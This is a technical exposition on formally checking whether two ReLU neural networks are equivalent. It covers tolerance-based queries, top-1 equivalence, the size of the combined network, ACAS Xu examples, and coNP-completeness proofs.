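The simplest repair is to replace s with a fixed tolerance δ, which gives up exact equivalence. The output becomes |y1 − y2| − δ, with −δ as an ordinary bias and no extra input. If no x in X makes this at least 0, the gap is below δ on all of X. Starting the slack interval at δ instead of 0 has the same effect, because the output is largest when s is smallest.

A small numerical error can now change the answer only when the gap is close to δ. With δ = 0.01 and an error of 10⁻⁶, a tool might report a counterexample whose gap is really 0.009999, but two identical networks give an output of −0.01, far below the threshold of 0. Missed counterexamples matter more. If the tool can miss outputs between 0 and τ, an UNSAT answer proves only that the gap is below δ + τ, so a careful user runs the query with δ − τ to prove that the gap is below δ.

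The query tests for a gap of at least δ, which suits definitions that require the gap to be strictly below δ. If the definition allows a gap of exactly δ, the query must again use a strict inequality and test for a gap greater than δ. The difference matters only in borderline cases such as N2 and N2′ with δ = 0.1, and in practice raising δ to 0.101 resolves them.

Networks trained separately or for different lengths of time almost never agree exactly, so little is lost by not requiring exact agreement. Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared three versions of a lane-keeping controller, saved after 30, 35 and 40 passes over the training data. Z3 needed about two seconds per pair to find an input with different steering outputs. It could not decide within ten minutes whether the outputs, which range from −1.04 to 1.04, ever differed by 0.5. The exact query was easy because the outputs differ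 on nearly every input, and the engineer would have learned little from the result.

### Two one-sided queries

The absolute value is there only to catch differences in both directions. One can also check each direction separately, using the outputs

y1 − y2 − δ and y2 − y1 − δ.

If neither output can reach 0 on X, then y1 − y2 stays strictly between −δ and δ. Both outputs are weighted sums of values that the two copies already compute, so this version needs no comparison neurons. Networks with k outputs need 2k queries, which together establish that the largest difference is below δ.

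For N1 and N2′ on [−1, 1] with δ = 0.05, the first query is satisfiable, for instance at x = 1, but the second is not, because y2 − y1 is never positive. The separate answers show that rounding has only lowered the output. This may be enough for the engineer, for example if the output is a braking distance estimate that must never be too high.

The drawback is that two classifiers with ten outputs require twenty searches through the same hidden neurons, although the searches can run in parallel and can all stop once one returns SAT. A tool that maximises an output doesn't need δ. It computes the maximum of y1 − y2 and the maximum of y2 − y1, and the networks are equivalent exactly when both are 0. Maximising also leads the solver towards a clear disagreement, but if the computed maximum is 10⁻⁹, the user still can't tell whether the networks differ or the solver made a small numerical error.

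### A tolerance small enough to be exact

If two ReLU networks have rational weights, and the input set is bounded and defined by linear inequalities with rational coefficients, then the largest gap between the networks is either 0 or at least some positive number δ that can be computed from their weights. With δ as the tolerance, some gap is at least δ exactly when some gap is not 0, so the query needs neither a slack input nor a strict inequality.

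The derivation first fixes an activation pattern, which specifies whether each ReLU neuron in both copies is active. Each input, each hidden neuron and the difference D = y1 − y2 gets its own variable. An active neuron equals its weighted sum plus bias, which must be at least 0. An inactive neuron equals 0, and its weighted sum plus bias must be at most 0. Together with the bounds on X, these conditions form a linear program. Sälzer and Lange use the same translation to show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time once the pattern is fixed.

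The conditions describe a bounded polytope, a region with flat sides, so if any input fits the pattern, D takes its maximum at a corner. A corner is the solution of m linear equations in m unknowns, where m is the number of variables. After clearing fractions, all coefficients are whole numbers, and Cramer's rule gives each coordinate of the corner as one determinant divided by another. If no coefficient exceeds C in size, Hadamard's inequality limits the denominator to (C√m)ᵐ. A fraction with a whole-number numerator and such a denominator is either 0 or at least

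δ = 1 / (C√m)ᵐ

in absolute value. The same bound applies to −D, to every other output and to every activation pattern, and there are only finitely many patterns. So the largest gap on X is either 0 or at least δ. Writing δ down takes about m × log₂(C√m) bits, which is polynomial in the size of the networks. Sälzer and Lange rely on the general form of this fact, that a rational linear program with an optimal solution has one of polynomial size.

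For N1 and N2′ on [−1, 1], the variables are x, four hidden neurons and D, so m = 6. Multiplying the equation that contains 1.9 by 10 makes the largest coefficient 19. The bound is then (19√6)⁶, about 10¹⁰, so any nonzero gap must be at least about 10⁻¹⁰, and the true gap is 0.1.

δ shrinks quickly as the networks grow. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each. Two networks of that size have 606 variables together. Even if all their weights, biases and input bounds were whole numbers of at most 256, δ would be about 10⁻²³⁰². That is too small for a 64-bit floating-point number to represent, and common linear programming solvers tolerate errors of about 10⁻⁶.

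The bound is pessimistic, but no method could make it large in general. For example, a chain of 1,100 neurons that each halve their input turns 1 into 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰, which rounds to 0 in 64-bit arithmetic. On [0, 1], the chain's computed outputs are therefore the same as those of a network that always outputs 0, although over the real numbers the two networks differ for every positive input.

The threshold is therefore useful mainly in proofs and for solvers with exact arithmetic, and exact solvers have simpler options. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) adds an extra variable to all strict inequalities in the linear program for a fixed pattern, maximises it, and checks whether the maximum is greater than 0. The extra variable is the slack input again, except that the solver now maximises it, and the only strict comparison is between one exact fraction and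 0.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) gives a certificate of disagreement that doesn't depend on the size of the gap. For networks compared on all possible inputs, the certificate is an activation pattern for which their difference is an affine function that isn't identically zero. For N1 and N2′, the pattern for positive x gives 0.1x, so it is enough to check that the coefficient isn't 0. If the inputs are restricted to a set X, the pattern's region must also overlap X properly. For example, N1 and N2 differ by −x − 1 for x below −1, but this region touches [−1, 1] only at x = −1, where the difference is 0.

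### Top-1 equivalence

To encode top-1 equivalence, let p₁, …, pₖ be the scores from N1 and q₁, …, qₖ those from N2. If ties go to the class with the lower index, N1 picks class i when pᵢ is greater than every score before it and at least as large as every score after it. With two classes, Eleftheriadis and colleagues give the solver this condition for a counterexample:

(p₁ ≥ p₂ and q₂ > q₁) or (p₂ > p₁ and q₁ ≥ q₂).

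With k classes, the two networks can pick different winners in k(k − 1) ways. For ten digits, that makes 90 cases, each with 18 inequalities. At least one inequality in each case is strict, because the network that picks the class with the higher index must score that class strictly above the one the other network picks.

The rules from Theorem 3 turn each case into a single output. For the first bracket it is

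−ReLU(p₂ − p₁) − ReLU(s − (q₂ − q₁)),

which is at least 0 exactly when p₁ ≥ p₂ and q₂ exceeds q₁ by at least s. The cases can run as separate queries, or a maximum can join them into one.

Closing the slack interval causes a less obvious failure here than for y4. With s = 0, the output above is 0 whenever both networks have a tie between the two classes. Two identical classifiers therefore fail the test if X contains a tie for first place. Scores change continuously, so every box on which a classifier predicts more than one class contains such a tie. On a small box around one image, where the prediction never changes, the closed version gives the right answer, so a developer who tests only on such boxes would not notice the mistake.

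A fixed tolerance also works less well here than before. Requiring q₂ − q₁ ≥ δ removes the strict inequality, but an UNSAT answer then proves only that N2 never scores the wrong class higher by δ or more. With δ = 0.05, the query would miss the earlier example where the scores change from (0.52, 0.48) to (0.48, 0.52).

The two papers by Teuber and colleagues treat ties differently. For each class j, both consider the inputs on which N1 ranks j first and compute the maximum amount by which any other score in N2 can exceed the score for j. The 2021 method guarantees equivalence if all these maxima are below 0. This is safe, but it gives no guarantee for identical networks that have a tie for the top score on some input, because a maximum is then exactly 0. The 2024 method reports a violation only if a maximum is above 0, so identical networks pass.

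That version allows N1 to have several top classes, and the order of the networks then matters. If N1 outputs (0.5, 0.5) and N2 outputs (0.6, 0.4), class 2 is a top class of N1 but not of N2, which counts as a violation. If the networks are swapped, there is no violation, because the only top class of the first network, class 1, is also a top class of the second. Under the lower-index rule, both networks pick class 1 in either order. An encoding of top-1 equivalence should therefore use the tie rule of the deployed software, especially if the compressed network produces low-precision integer scores, where exact ties are more likely.

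## What the construction adds in size

Isac and colleagues state, without a derivation, that the combined network has size O(|N1| + |N2|), where size is the number of neurons. This means its size is at most a fixed multiple of the sum of the two original sizes. Counting the neurons directly confirms this for networks of equal depth, and the multiple can be as small as 1. If the depths differ, whether the claim holds depends on which connections the combined network may use. The number of neurons is also a poor guide to how much storage the network needs, and a worse one to how much work a verifier has to do.

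### Counting neurons

Let N1 and N2 have n inputs, k outputs and the same number of hidden layers, with h1 and h2 hidden neurons in total. Sizes include the inputs, so |N1| = n + h1 + k and |N2| = n + h2 + k. The combined network contains:

- n inputs, which both copies share
- h1 + h2 hidden neurons
- 2k output neurons, k from each copy
- 2k comparison ReLUs, two for each pair of matching outputs
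- one final output, y3

This adds up to |N1| + |N2| + 2k + 1 − n. There is at least one input, and 2k is at most |N1| + |N2|, so the total is at most 2(|N1| + |N2|).

The construction can omit the 2k output neurons of the copies. They apply no ReLU, so each comparison neuron can compute the difference of two outputs directly from the last hidden layers. This reduces the total to |N1| + |N2| + 1 − n, which is never more than the two networks have combined. In the running example, the construction then has one input, four hidden neurons, two comparison neurons and one output. That is 8 neurons, the same as N1 and N2 combined, which have 4 each.

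The construction in the proof of Theorem 3 uses one neuron for each of the 2k inequalities, then joins the conditions two at a time, with three neurons per step. This adds 2k + 3(2k − 1) = 8k − 3 neurons, or 37 for five outputs, compared with 11 when all the conditions are joined at once. Both counts grow linearly in k.

Allowing a tolerance δ need not make the construction larger. Applying the "and" rule to the conditions "y1ᵢ − y2ᵢ is at most δ" and "y2ᵢ − y1ᵢ is at most δ" gives a sum of terms −ReLU(y1ᵢ − y2ᵢ − δ) and −ReLU(y2ᵢ − y1ᵢ − δ). This sum is at least 0 exactly when the largest gap is at most δ, and it uses the same 2k ReLUs, with δ in their biases. Computing the largest gap explicitly, as a maximum of five absolute values, would take about ten more ReLUs in three more layers.

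The disagreement query also needs the slack input s, which enters only at the final output. With a skip connection (an edge that jumps over layers), s adds one neuron, the input itself. Otherwise, a chain of ReLUs has to carry s forward, with one neuron in each hidden layer and one in the comparison layer. For L hidden layers, s then adds L + 2 neurons including the input, so the running example grows from 8 neurons to 11. Every hidden layer contains at least one neuron of each copy, so L is at most h1 and the bound stays linear.

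### Networks of unequal depth

Now suppose N1 has L1 hidden layers and N2 has only L2, a gap of g = L1 − L2. The combined network has L1 + 1 hidden layers, including the comparison layer. The comparison neurons need values from both networks, but N2's are ready g layers before N1's. With skip connections, the comparison neurons can take input directly from N2's last hidden layer, and the count above doesn't change. In a strictly layered network, where every neuron takes input only from the previous layer, extra neurons must carry N2's values across the gap.

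Isac and colleagues define networks as strictly layered, but in their proof they use a skip connection for s and then explain how a chain can replace it. They do not mention depth in their remark about two networks.

Passing a nonnegative number, such as the slack input, through the hidden layers takes one neuron per layer, while a number that may have either sign takes two, since y = ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y). According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), passing d signed values through L hidden layers takes 2d neurons per layer and 2d(L + 1) nonzero weights.

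The padding can go in several places:

- After the last hidden layer, it costs one neuron per layer for each neuron in that layer, because the values there have already passed through a ReLU.
- After the outputs, it costs 2k neurons per layer, or k if a lower bound on each output is known and can be subtracted first.
- Before the first hidden layer, it delays the whole of N2 and costs n neurons per layer. The input set is a box, so subtracting each coordinate's lower bound makes the inputs non-negative.

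Padding can also go between two hidden layers, and it usually adds the fewest neurons where the network is narrowest. If N1 from the running example needed two padding layers, carrying its two hidden values through them would take four neurons, while carrying its output |x|, which is never negative, would take two.

Xiang and Shao add padding layers after the last hidden layer, using identity matrices and neurons without ReLUs. Using ReLU neurons there instead would not change the result. Padding with ReLU neurons after the output layer would be a mistake, because a single ReLU would turn an output of −0.3 into 0 and the comparison would use the wrong number.

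The total stays linear if the number of outputs is bounded. Padding after the outputs takes 2·k·g neurons, and g is at most h1 because each of N1's hidden layers has at least one neuron. For k = 1, the padding is therefore at most 2·h1, whatever the shapes of the networks. The total also stays linear if the number of inputs is bounded or if N2 has at least one narrow layer.

The linear bound can fail when every layer of N2 is wide. Suppose N1 has 100 hidden layers of width 1, N2 has one hidden layer of width 100, and both have 100 inputs and 100 outputs, so each has 300 neurons. Carrying N2's values across the 99 extra layers takes at least 99 × 100 = 9,900 padding neurons by any of the three methods. The combined network has 100 inputs, 200 original hidden neurons, 9,900 padding neurons, 200 comparison neurons and one output, for a total of 10,401 neurons, compared with 600 in the originals.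 With m in place of 100, the originals have 6m neurons together and the padding has m(m − 1), so no fixed multiple of the originals' size bounds the size of the combined network.

This example is somewhat artificial. A chain of single ReLUs can only compute a linear function cut off at one or both ends, and two ReLUs in one layer can do the same. A preprocessor could therefore collapse the hundred layers and remove the gap, but the check would no longer use an exact copy of N1. Slightly wider chains are harder to collapse. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is already NP-complete for feedforward ReLU networks of width 4, which is a standard sign that no fast general method is known. Making N1 four neurons wide would leave the 9,900 padding neurons in place.

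The need for padding comes from the layered format. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) translates each network into a logical formula, with variables for the neurons and a condition for each ReLU. A query about several networks contains one such formula for each network. The layers of different networks don't have to line up, so a solver that takes formulas as input needs no padding.

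### Weights and zeros

The copies keep all their weights. If the 2k comparison neurons read the copies' outputs, each adds two weights, and the final output adds another 2k. The combined network then has W1 + W2 + 6k nonzero weights, where W1 and W2 are the numbers of nonzero weights in the original networks.

The block-diagonal matrices take no more room than the original weight matrices if a program stores only their two blocks, but a program that stores each matrix in full also stores the zeros that keep the copies of N1 and N2 separate. If a layer of N1 maps p1 values to q1 and the corresponding layer of N2 maps p2 values to q2, the full matrix has (p1 + p2)(q1 + q2) entries, of which p1q2 + p2q1 are these zeros.

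Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2019), in *Efficient Approximation of High-dimensional Functions With Neural Networks*, work out how many parameters (weights and biases) a merged network can have when stored densely. For two networks of the same shape, it has at most twice as many as the pair combined. For different shapes, the number can grow with the square of the pair's total. In their example, one network has hidden layers of width l and 1, and the other has widths 1 and l. With l = 100 and one shared input, each network has 303 parameters. Merging puts the two wide layers in consecutive positions, so the dense version has 10,708 parameters, although the number of neurons hardly changes.

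Their remedy is to delay one network until the other has finished, so that the two networks' wide layers are never side by side. Identity layers carry the waiting values, and the combined parameter count is again linear in the networks' total, with a factor that depends on the numbers of inputs, outputs and networks. This suits their purpose of proving that small networks can approximate certain functions. For verification, however, it roughly doubles the depth, while storing the blocks separately avoids the zeros without extra layers.

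Padding greatly increases dense storage. In the example with 100 layers, each of the 99 padding steps needs a 101 × 101 matrix, for a total of about a million entries, while the two original networks have 20,299 weights. Stored sparsely, the padding adds only 9,900 weights. The construction therefore increases the number of neurons 17-fold and dense entries 50-fold, but nonzero weights only modestly. A deeper N1 would break the linear bound for nonzero weights too. With 10,000 layers of width 1, the original networks have 30,199 weights and the padding adds 999,900.

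A tool that supports version 2.0 of VNN-LIB needs no merged file, because the user assigns a model file to each declared network when calling the solver, as Roy and colleagues describe. The zeros and the padding then appear only if the solver merges the networks internally.

### Number sizes

The number of weights doesn't account for the length of each one. Bollig assumes that a rational weight is written as a numerator and a denominator in binary, so its length is the number of digits in both. Copying leaves the original weights unchanged, and the comparison neurons use only 1 and −1. If the copies' output layers are merged into the comparison neurons, those neurons also need differences of biases, such as 1/3 − 1/7 = 4/21. At worst the denominators multiply, so their lengths add. The total length of the description therefore stays linear in the lengths of the originals, provided that zero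 weights are not written out.

The only long number the construction adds is the tolerance, if it is set small enough to make the check exact. For two networks of ACAS Xu size with whole-number weights of at most 256, this tolerance was about 10⁻²³⁰², which takes about 7,650 bits to write. The networks' 26,000 weights take about 260,000 bits at ten bits each, so the tolerance adds roughly 3% to the size of the description.

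A typical computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, which is why *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) pays special attention to networks with bounded, quantized weights. If N2 is a quantized copy of N1 and the merged file uses a single 32-bit format, N2's 8-bit weights become 32-bit numbers and take up four times as much space.

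### A pair of ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu uses 45 networks, each for a different combination of the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost. *Reluplex* (2017) used them as its case study. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), all 45 have 5 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 50 neurons and 5 outputs. Because each network covers a different situation, a realistic check would compare it with a retrained or quantized version of itself rather than with another of the 45. Checking the whole system would take 45 such comparisons.

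One such network has 5 × 50 + 5 × 50 × 50 + 50 × 5 = 13,000 weights. The combined network for the equality test, leaving out biases, looks like this:

| Part | Neurons | Nonzero weights | Entries if stored densely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | 5 | – | – |
| First hidden layer | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Hidden layers 2 to 6 | 500 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Outputs of the copies | 10 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Comparison ReLUs | 10 | 20 | 100 |
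| Final output | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 626 | 26,030 | 51,610 |

The two copies alone have 26,000 weights, or 51,500 entries when stored as dense matrices. The first hidden layer's matrix has no zeros because both copies take the same five inputs. In the later layers, half of the entries are zeros.

Merging the output layers into the comparison neurons removes 10 neurons but adds 480 weights, because each comparison neuron then takes 100 hidden values as input instead of two outputs. The merged network has 616 neurons, slightly fewer than the 620 in the two original networks combined. The slack input and its chain bring the disagreement query to 624 neurons.

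The delayed arrangement of Cheridito and colleagues would need 39,300 dense entries for the copies, about a quarter fewer than ordinary merging. It would also have 13 hidden layers before the comparison layer, instead of 6.

At four bytes per number, even the dense version takes about 200 kilobytes, so at this scale storage is no obstacle.

### Search effort

A ReLU network is affine on each region of inputs that share an activation pattern. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states as a theorem that a network with N ReLUs is a union of at most 2ᴺ such affine pieces, one for each pattern that can occur. In the worst case, an exact verifier may have to examine them all.

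If N1 has a ReLUs and N2 has b, they have at most 2ᵃ and 2ᵇ activation patterns respectively. Analysing the networks separately would mean at most 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ cases, but in the combined network any pattern of N1 may occur with any pattern of N2, which gives up to 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ. In the ACAS Xu pair, each network alone has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), and the combined network has up to 2⁶⁰⁰ (about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰). Doubling the number of neurons therefore squares the worst-case number of patterns. The comparison neurons add much less. The two ReLUs for each output depend on the sign of the same difference, so each output doubles the number of cases, and five outputs multiply it by 32.

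Few of these patterns occur on real inputs. Before the comparison layer, each region of the combined network is the overlap of a region of N1 and a region of N2. On [−2, 2], N1 has two regions, which meet at 0, and N2 has three, with boundaries at −1 and 0. Together they also have three, although their four ReLUs allow 16 patterns. If N1 has r1 regions and N2 has r2, there are at most r1 + r2 − 1 overlaps when the networks have a single input. With two or more inputs, there can be as many as r1 × r2. This happens, for example, when N1 depends only on the first coordinate and N2 only on the second, because their regions then form a grid.

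The number of inputs limits the growth in shallow networks. Each neuron in a single hidden layer cuts the *n*-dimensional input space with one hyperplane, so *a* neurons create at most C(*a*, 0) + C(*a*, 1) + … + C(*a*, *n*) regions, where C(*a*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the *a* neurons. For five inputs, this is about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions with 300 neurons and 6.4 × 10¹¹ with 600. Merging two 300-neuron networks therefore multiplies the limit by about 32, far less than 2³⁰⁰. This limit doesn't apply to ACAS Xu, because six hidden layers can create many more regions than one.

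Some neurons never cause a case split. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a ReLU that is active on every allowed input can be treated as the identity, and one that is always inactive as zero. On [−1, 1], for example, ReLU(x + 1) in N2 is always active. The neurons that carry the slack input or pad a network with non-negative values are also always active. The 9,900 padding neurons in the earlier example therefore add no cases, though a verifier still has to compute bounds for them. Padding with signed values adds cases only in its first layer, because every later layer receives non-negative numbers.

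Exact integer encodings show the same growth. A mixed-integer program has linear constraints and some variables that can only be 0 or 1. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) gives the usual encoding of r = ReLU(v), where v is known to lie between l ≤ 0 and u ≥ 0 and t is a binary variable:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ v, r ≤ u·t, r ≤ v − l(1 − t).

If t = 1, the second and fourth constraints force r = v. If t = 0, the first and third force r = 0, and the second then requires v to be at most 0. Each ReLU in the two copies that can switch needs its own t, so the copies need up to a + b binary variables. The two comparison ReLUs for an output can share one, since at most one of them is positive. The ACAS Xu pair needs up to 605 binary variables, or 610 without sharing.

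Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, run into this problem when they run one network on several perturbed images and ask whether the same perturbation can fool it on all of them. The number of integer variables grows in proportion to the number of runs, and solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables. They also calculate that if a verifier limited to 10,000 subproblems splits two copies jointly and evenly, each copy gets only 100 cases, since 100 × 100 = 10,000. Splitting each copy separately would allow 5,000 cases per copy. But separate splitting can't fully replace joint splitting in equivalence checking, because the gap depends on what both copies do at the same input.

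Tools that compute output ranges also face this growth. Mo and colleagues' method splits a set of values in two whenever a ReLU's input can be positive or negative, and they warn that the number of sets may grow exponentially.

### More than two networks

For m networks, it is enough to compare each of the others with the first, since equality carries over from one pair to the next. This takes 2k(m − 1) comparison ReLUs. If the networks have equal depth and the comparison neurons absorb the output layers, the combined size is

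|N1| + … + |Nm| + (m − 2)k − (m − 1)n + 1,

which is again linear in the total. Ten networks of ACAS Xu size give 3,096 neurons, 90 of which are comparison ReLUs. Closeness within δ does not carry over in the same way, so requiring it for every pair means comparing every pair, with km(m − 1) ReLUs, or 450 in this case.

Dense storage wastes more space as more networks are merged. Merging m networks of the same shape gives matrices with m² blocks, of which only m contain weights. The ten ACAS Xu copies together have 130,000 weights, but their dense matrices have 1,277,500 entries.

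The worst-case number of patterns is the product over all the networks, which is 2³⁰⁰⁰ for ten copies. An equivalence check can avoid searching that space, because the ten networks are equivalent exactly when the first is equivalent to each of the other nine. Nine separate disagreement queries are therefore enough, each with at most 2⁶⁰⁰ patterns, not counting the comparison neurons. The agreement query can't be split this way, because a single input has to make all the networks agree. If N1 agrees with N2 only at x = 0 and with a third network only at x = 1, both pairwise agreement queries are satisfiable, but the query for all three is not.

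## How hard equivalence checking is

The pattern counts in the last section limit only the method of going through the cases. Complexity theory suggests that, for almost all classes of ReLU networks, no cleverer method can avoid that search.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length). An NP-complete problem is a hardest problem in NP, in the sense that every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that no such method exists. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a certificate. A coNP-complete problem is a hardest problem in coNP in the same sense, and most researchers believe that some of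 its "yes" answers have no such certificate.

Equivalence checking is the complement of an NP problem, deciding whether two networks disagree on some input. If equivalence checking is coNP-complete, we should expect that no method is fast on every pair, and that some equivalent pairs have no short proof of equivalence in any format. Both expectations concern the worst case, so a particular pair can still be easy to check.

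### What the reduction proves

The disagreement query turns two networks into one reachability query. Padding can make the combined network much larger than the originals, but only polynomially larger, and building it takes polynomial time. Finding a disagreement is therefore no harder than reachability, up to a polynomial factor, and if reachability is in NP, so is finding a disagreement.

The 2017 Reluplex paper gave the first published proof that reachability is in NP, but the proof had a gap. Its certificate was a suitable input x, which is checked by running the network on x and looking at the output. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that the proof doesn't limit how many digits x needs. If the only suitable inputs had exponentially many digits, just reading the certificate would take exponential time.

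They repair this by guessing the activation pattern instead, which takes one bit per ReLU. Fixing the pattern leaves the linear program described earlier, which is solvable in polynomial time. For N1 and N2′ on [−1, 1], the pattern for positive x is such a certificate.

The repair also makes the original idea work, because the linear program has a solution of polynomial length, so some suitable input has few enough digits. The same proof works for every piecewise linear activation function. It also shows that the problem is easy when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the problem grows, because a computer can then try all the patterns in polynomial time.

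### Why reachability is hard

The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) is to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. Here the known problem is satisfiability. Given a formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C", the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

A network's inputs are real numbers, so the translation must stop a solver from choosing something between true and false. The Reluplex paper used a small group of neurons that was supposed to accept only values near 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that it accepts every value between 0 and 1, and replaced it with one based on |x − ½|. With this they proved that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough for hardness. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

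y(x) = |x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½| − (one penalty for each clause).

The penalty for "A or B or not C" is ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), where a, b and c are the inputs for A, B and C. If all three are 0 or 1, the penalty is 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false. When every input lies between 0 and 1, the absolute values add up to at most n/2, and they reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The penalties can only lower the total, so y reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Subtracting n/2 from the output bias gives an ordinary reachability query on a network with 2n + m ReLUs.

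Verification remains hard for compressed networks. Sälzer and Lange also proved that verification queries stay NP-hard when every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number. Networks quantized to the weights −1, 0 and 1 fall into this class. The queries also stay hard when each neuron has at most two incoming connections, as in a heavily pruned network. Verification may be even harder with exact integer arithmetic. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantized networks against bit-level specifications is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

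### Turning any verification query into an equivalence check

So far, equivalence checking could still be easier than reachability. To rule this out, we need a translation in the other direction. Teuber and colleagues provided one for equivalence within δ in 2021. Their starting point is a network N with linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, each stating that some weighted sum is at most some bound. They leave N as the first network and build the second like this:

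1. For each condition, compute its excess e, the weighted sum minus the bound. The condition holds when e ≤ 0. A neuron then computes ReLU(e + δ), which is at most δ exactly when the condition holds.
2. Find the largest of these values, d, by comparing them in pairs. The formula ReLU(a + ReLU(b − a)) gives the larger of two non-negative numbers a and b.
3. Compute the bump ReLU(2δ − d). It is at least δ exactly when d is at most δ, which means that all the conditions hold.
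4. Output N(x) plus the bump.

The two networks differ by exactly the bump, so an input has a gap of at least δ if and only if it satisfies the original query.

For example, one query is whether N1 can reach 0.9 on [−1, 1], with δ = 0.1. Its conditions are x ≤ 1, −x ≤ 1 and −y ≤ −0.9, where y is the output of N1.

| x | ReLU(e + δ) for the three conditions | d | Bump | Conditions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
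| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no, the output is too low |
| 0.95 | 0.05, 0, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | yes |
| 2 | 1.1, 0, 0 | 1.1 | 0 | no, x is outside the interval |

The bump reaches 0.1 only where the query is satisfied. The second network includes the conditions on x, so the construction works even if the equivalence check covers all real inputs.

For a reachability query, it is enough to compare ReLU(N(x) + δ) with a network that always outputs 0. Their outputs differ by at least δ exactly when N(x) ≥ 0.

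Together with membership in NP, this makes finding a gap of at least δ NP-complete and proving equivalence within δ coNP-complete. The membership proof in the 2021 paper contains the same mistake of guessing an input. Teuber and colleagues acknowledged the mistake in 2024 and noted that guessing an activation pattern instead fixes the proof.

The construction works for every positive δ, so a large tolerance doesn't make the worst case easier. Similarity between the networks doesn't make it easier either, since the second network contains a complete copy of the first and adds a few neurons for the conditions.

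### Top-1 equivalence

The bump doesn't directly apply to top-1 equivalence because a counterexample needs one class to score strictly higher than another, while the bump only has to reach δ. In their 2024 paper, Teuber and colleagues therefore began by proving that verification is NP-complete even if all the conditions are strict inequalities.

The reduction then uses two classifiers with two classes each. The first scores class 1 as N's first output plus 1 and class 2 as the same output minus 1, so it always picks class 1. The second computes the largest excess e among all the conditions and scores class 1 as e and class 2 as −e. It picks class 2 exactly when e is below 0, which means every strict condition holds. The classifiers disagree on some input exactly when the original query is satisfiable, so top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete, even with two classes.

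### One hidden layer or two

These proofs allow networks of any depth. For shallow networks, the difficulty depends on exactly what the user wants to know:

| Hidden layers | Question | Inputs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | Are N1 and N2 equal? | all real inputs | polynomial time |
| one | Is N1 never larger than N2? | all real inputs | coNP-complete |
| one | Do they differ by at most δ? | a box | coNP-complete |
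| any fixed number from two up | Are they equal? | all real inputs | coNP-complete |
| no limit, at most four neurons per layer | Do they differ by at most δ? | the interval [0, 1] | coNP-complete |

The two rows about equality on all real inputs come from *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, by Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman. The paper is mainly about counting the affine pieces of a network, and the equivalence result is a corollary.

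For networks with one hidden layer, the method starts from the difference D = N1 − N2, which also has one hidden layer because subtraction needs no ReLUs. Each hidden neuron bends D along the set of inputs where its weighted sum plus bias is zero. This set is a point for one input, a line for two, and a hyperplane in general. Bends from different neurons can cancel only if they lie along the same hyperplane, because each hyperplane contains points that lie on none of the others.

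The algorithm groups the neurons by hyperplane and adds up the bends in each group. If any total is nonzero, D is not affine, so the networks differ. If every total is zero, D is affine, and the algorithm evaluates it at n + 1 points in general position, such as the origin and one other point on each axis. An affine function of n inputs that is zero at all of these points is zero everywhere.

In the running example,

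D(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x + 1) − 1.

Three neurons change the slope of D at x = 0, by 1, 1 and −2. These changes add up to 0, so D has no bend there. The fourth neuron changes the slope by 1 at x = −1, and nothing cancels it, so N1 and N2 are not equal everywhere on the real line. With N2′ in place of N2, the changes at x = 0 add up to 1 + 1 − 1.9 = 0.1, so the rounded weight leaves a detectable bend in D.

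The corollary covers all real inputs, but the argument also works on a box if the algorithm ignores hyperplanes that miss the box's interior. On [−1, 1], the bend at −1 lies on the boundary, so D is affine on the interval. D(0) and D(1) are both 0, which proves without a search that N1 and N2 are equal there.

**Two hidden layers.** A neuron in the second layer reads values that have already been bent, so whether it is ever active can depend on a combination of many first-layer neurons. Stargalla and colleagues use this to translate satisfiability into an equality check. For a formula with n variables, they set ε = 1/(n + 1) and build a network that computes

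f(x) = ReLU(ε − (distance term) − (clause penalties)).

The distance term adds up, over all inputs, how far each one is from the nearer of 0 and 1. The clause penalties are the same as in the earlier construction. There are three cases:

- At an input that encodes a satisfying choice, the distance term and the penalties are 0, so f equals ε.
- If some coordinate is at least ε away from both 0 and 1, the distance term alone is at least ε, and f is 0.
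- If every coordinate is within ε of 0 or 1, but the nearest true/false choice violates a clause, then each of the clause's literals (variables or negated variables) is worth at most ε. The clause has at most n literals, so its penalty is at least 1 − nε = ε, and f is 0 again.

So f is zero everywhere exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and checking whether f is equivalent to a network that always outputs 0 decides whether the formula is satisfiable. For networks with more than two hidden layers, the proof adds layers that pass the value on unchanged.

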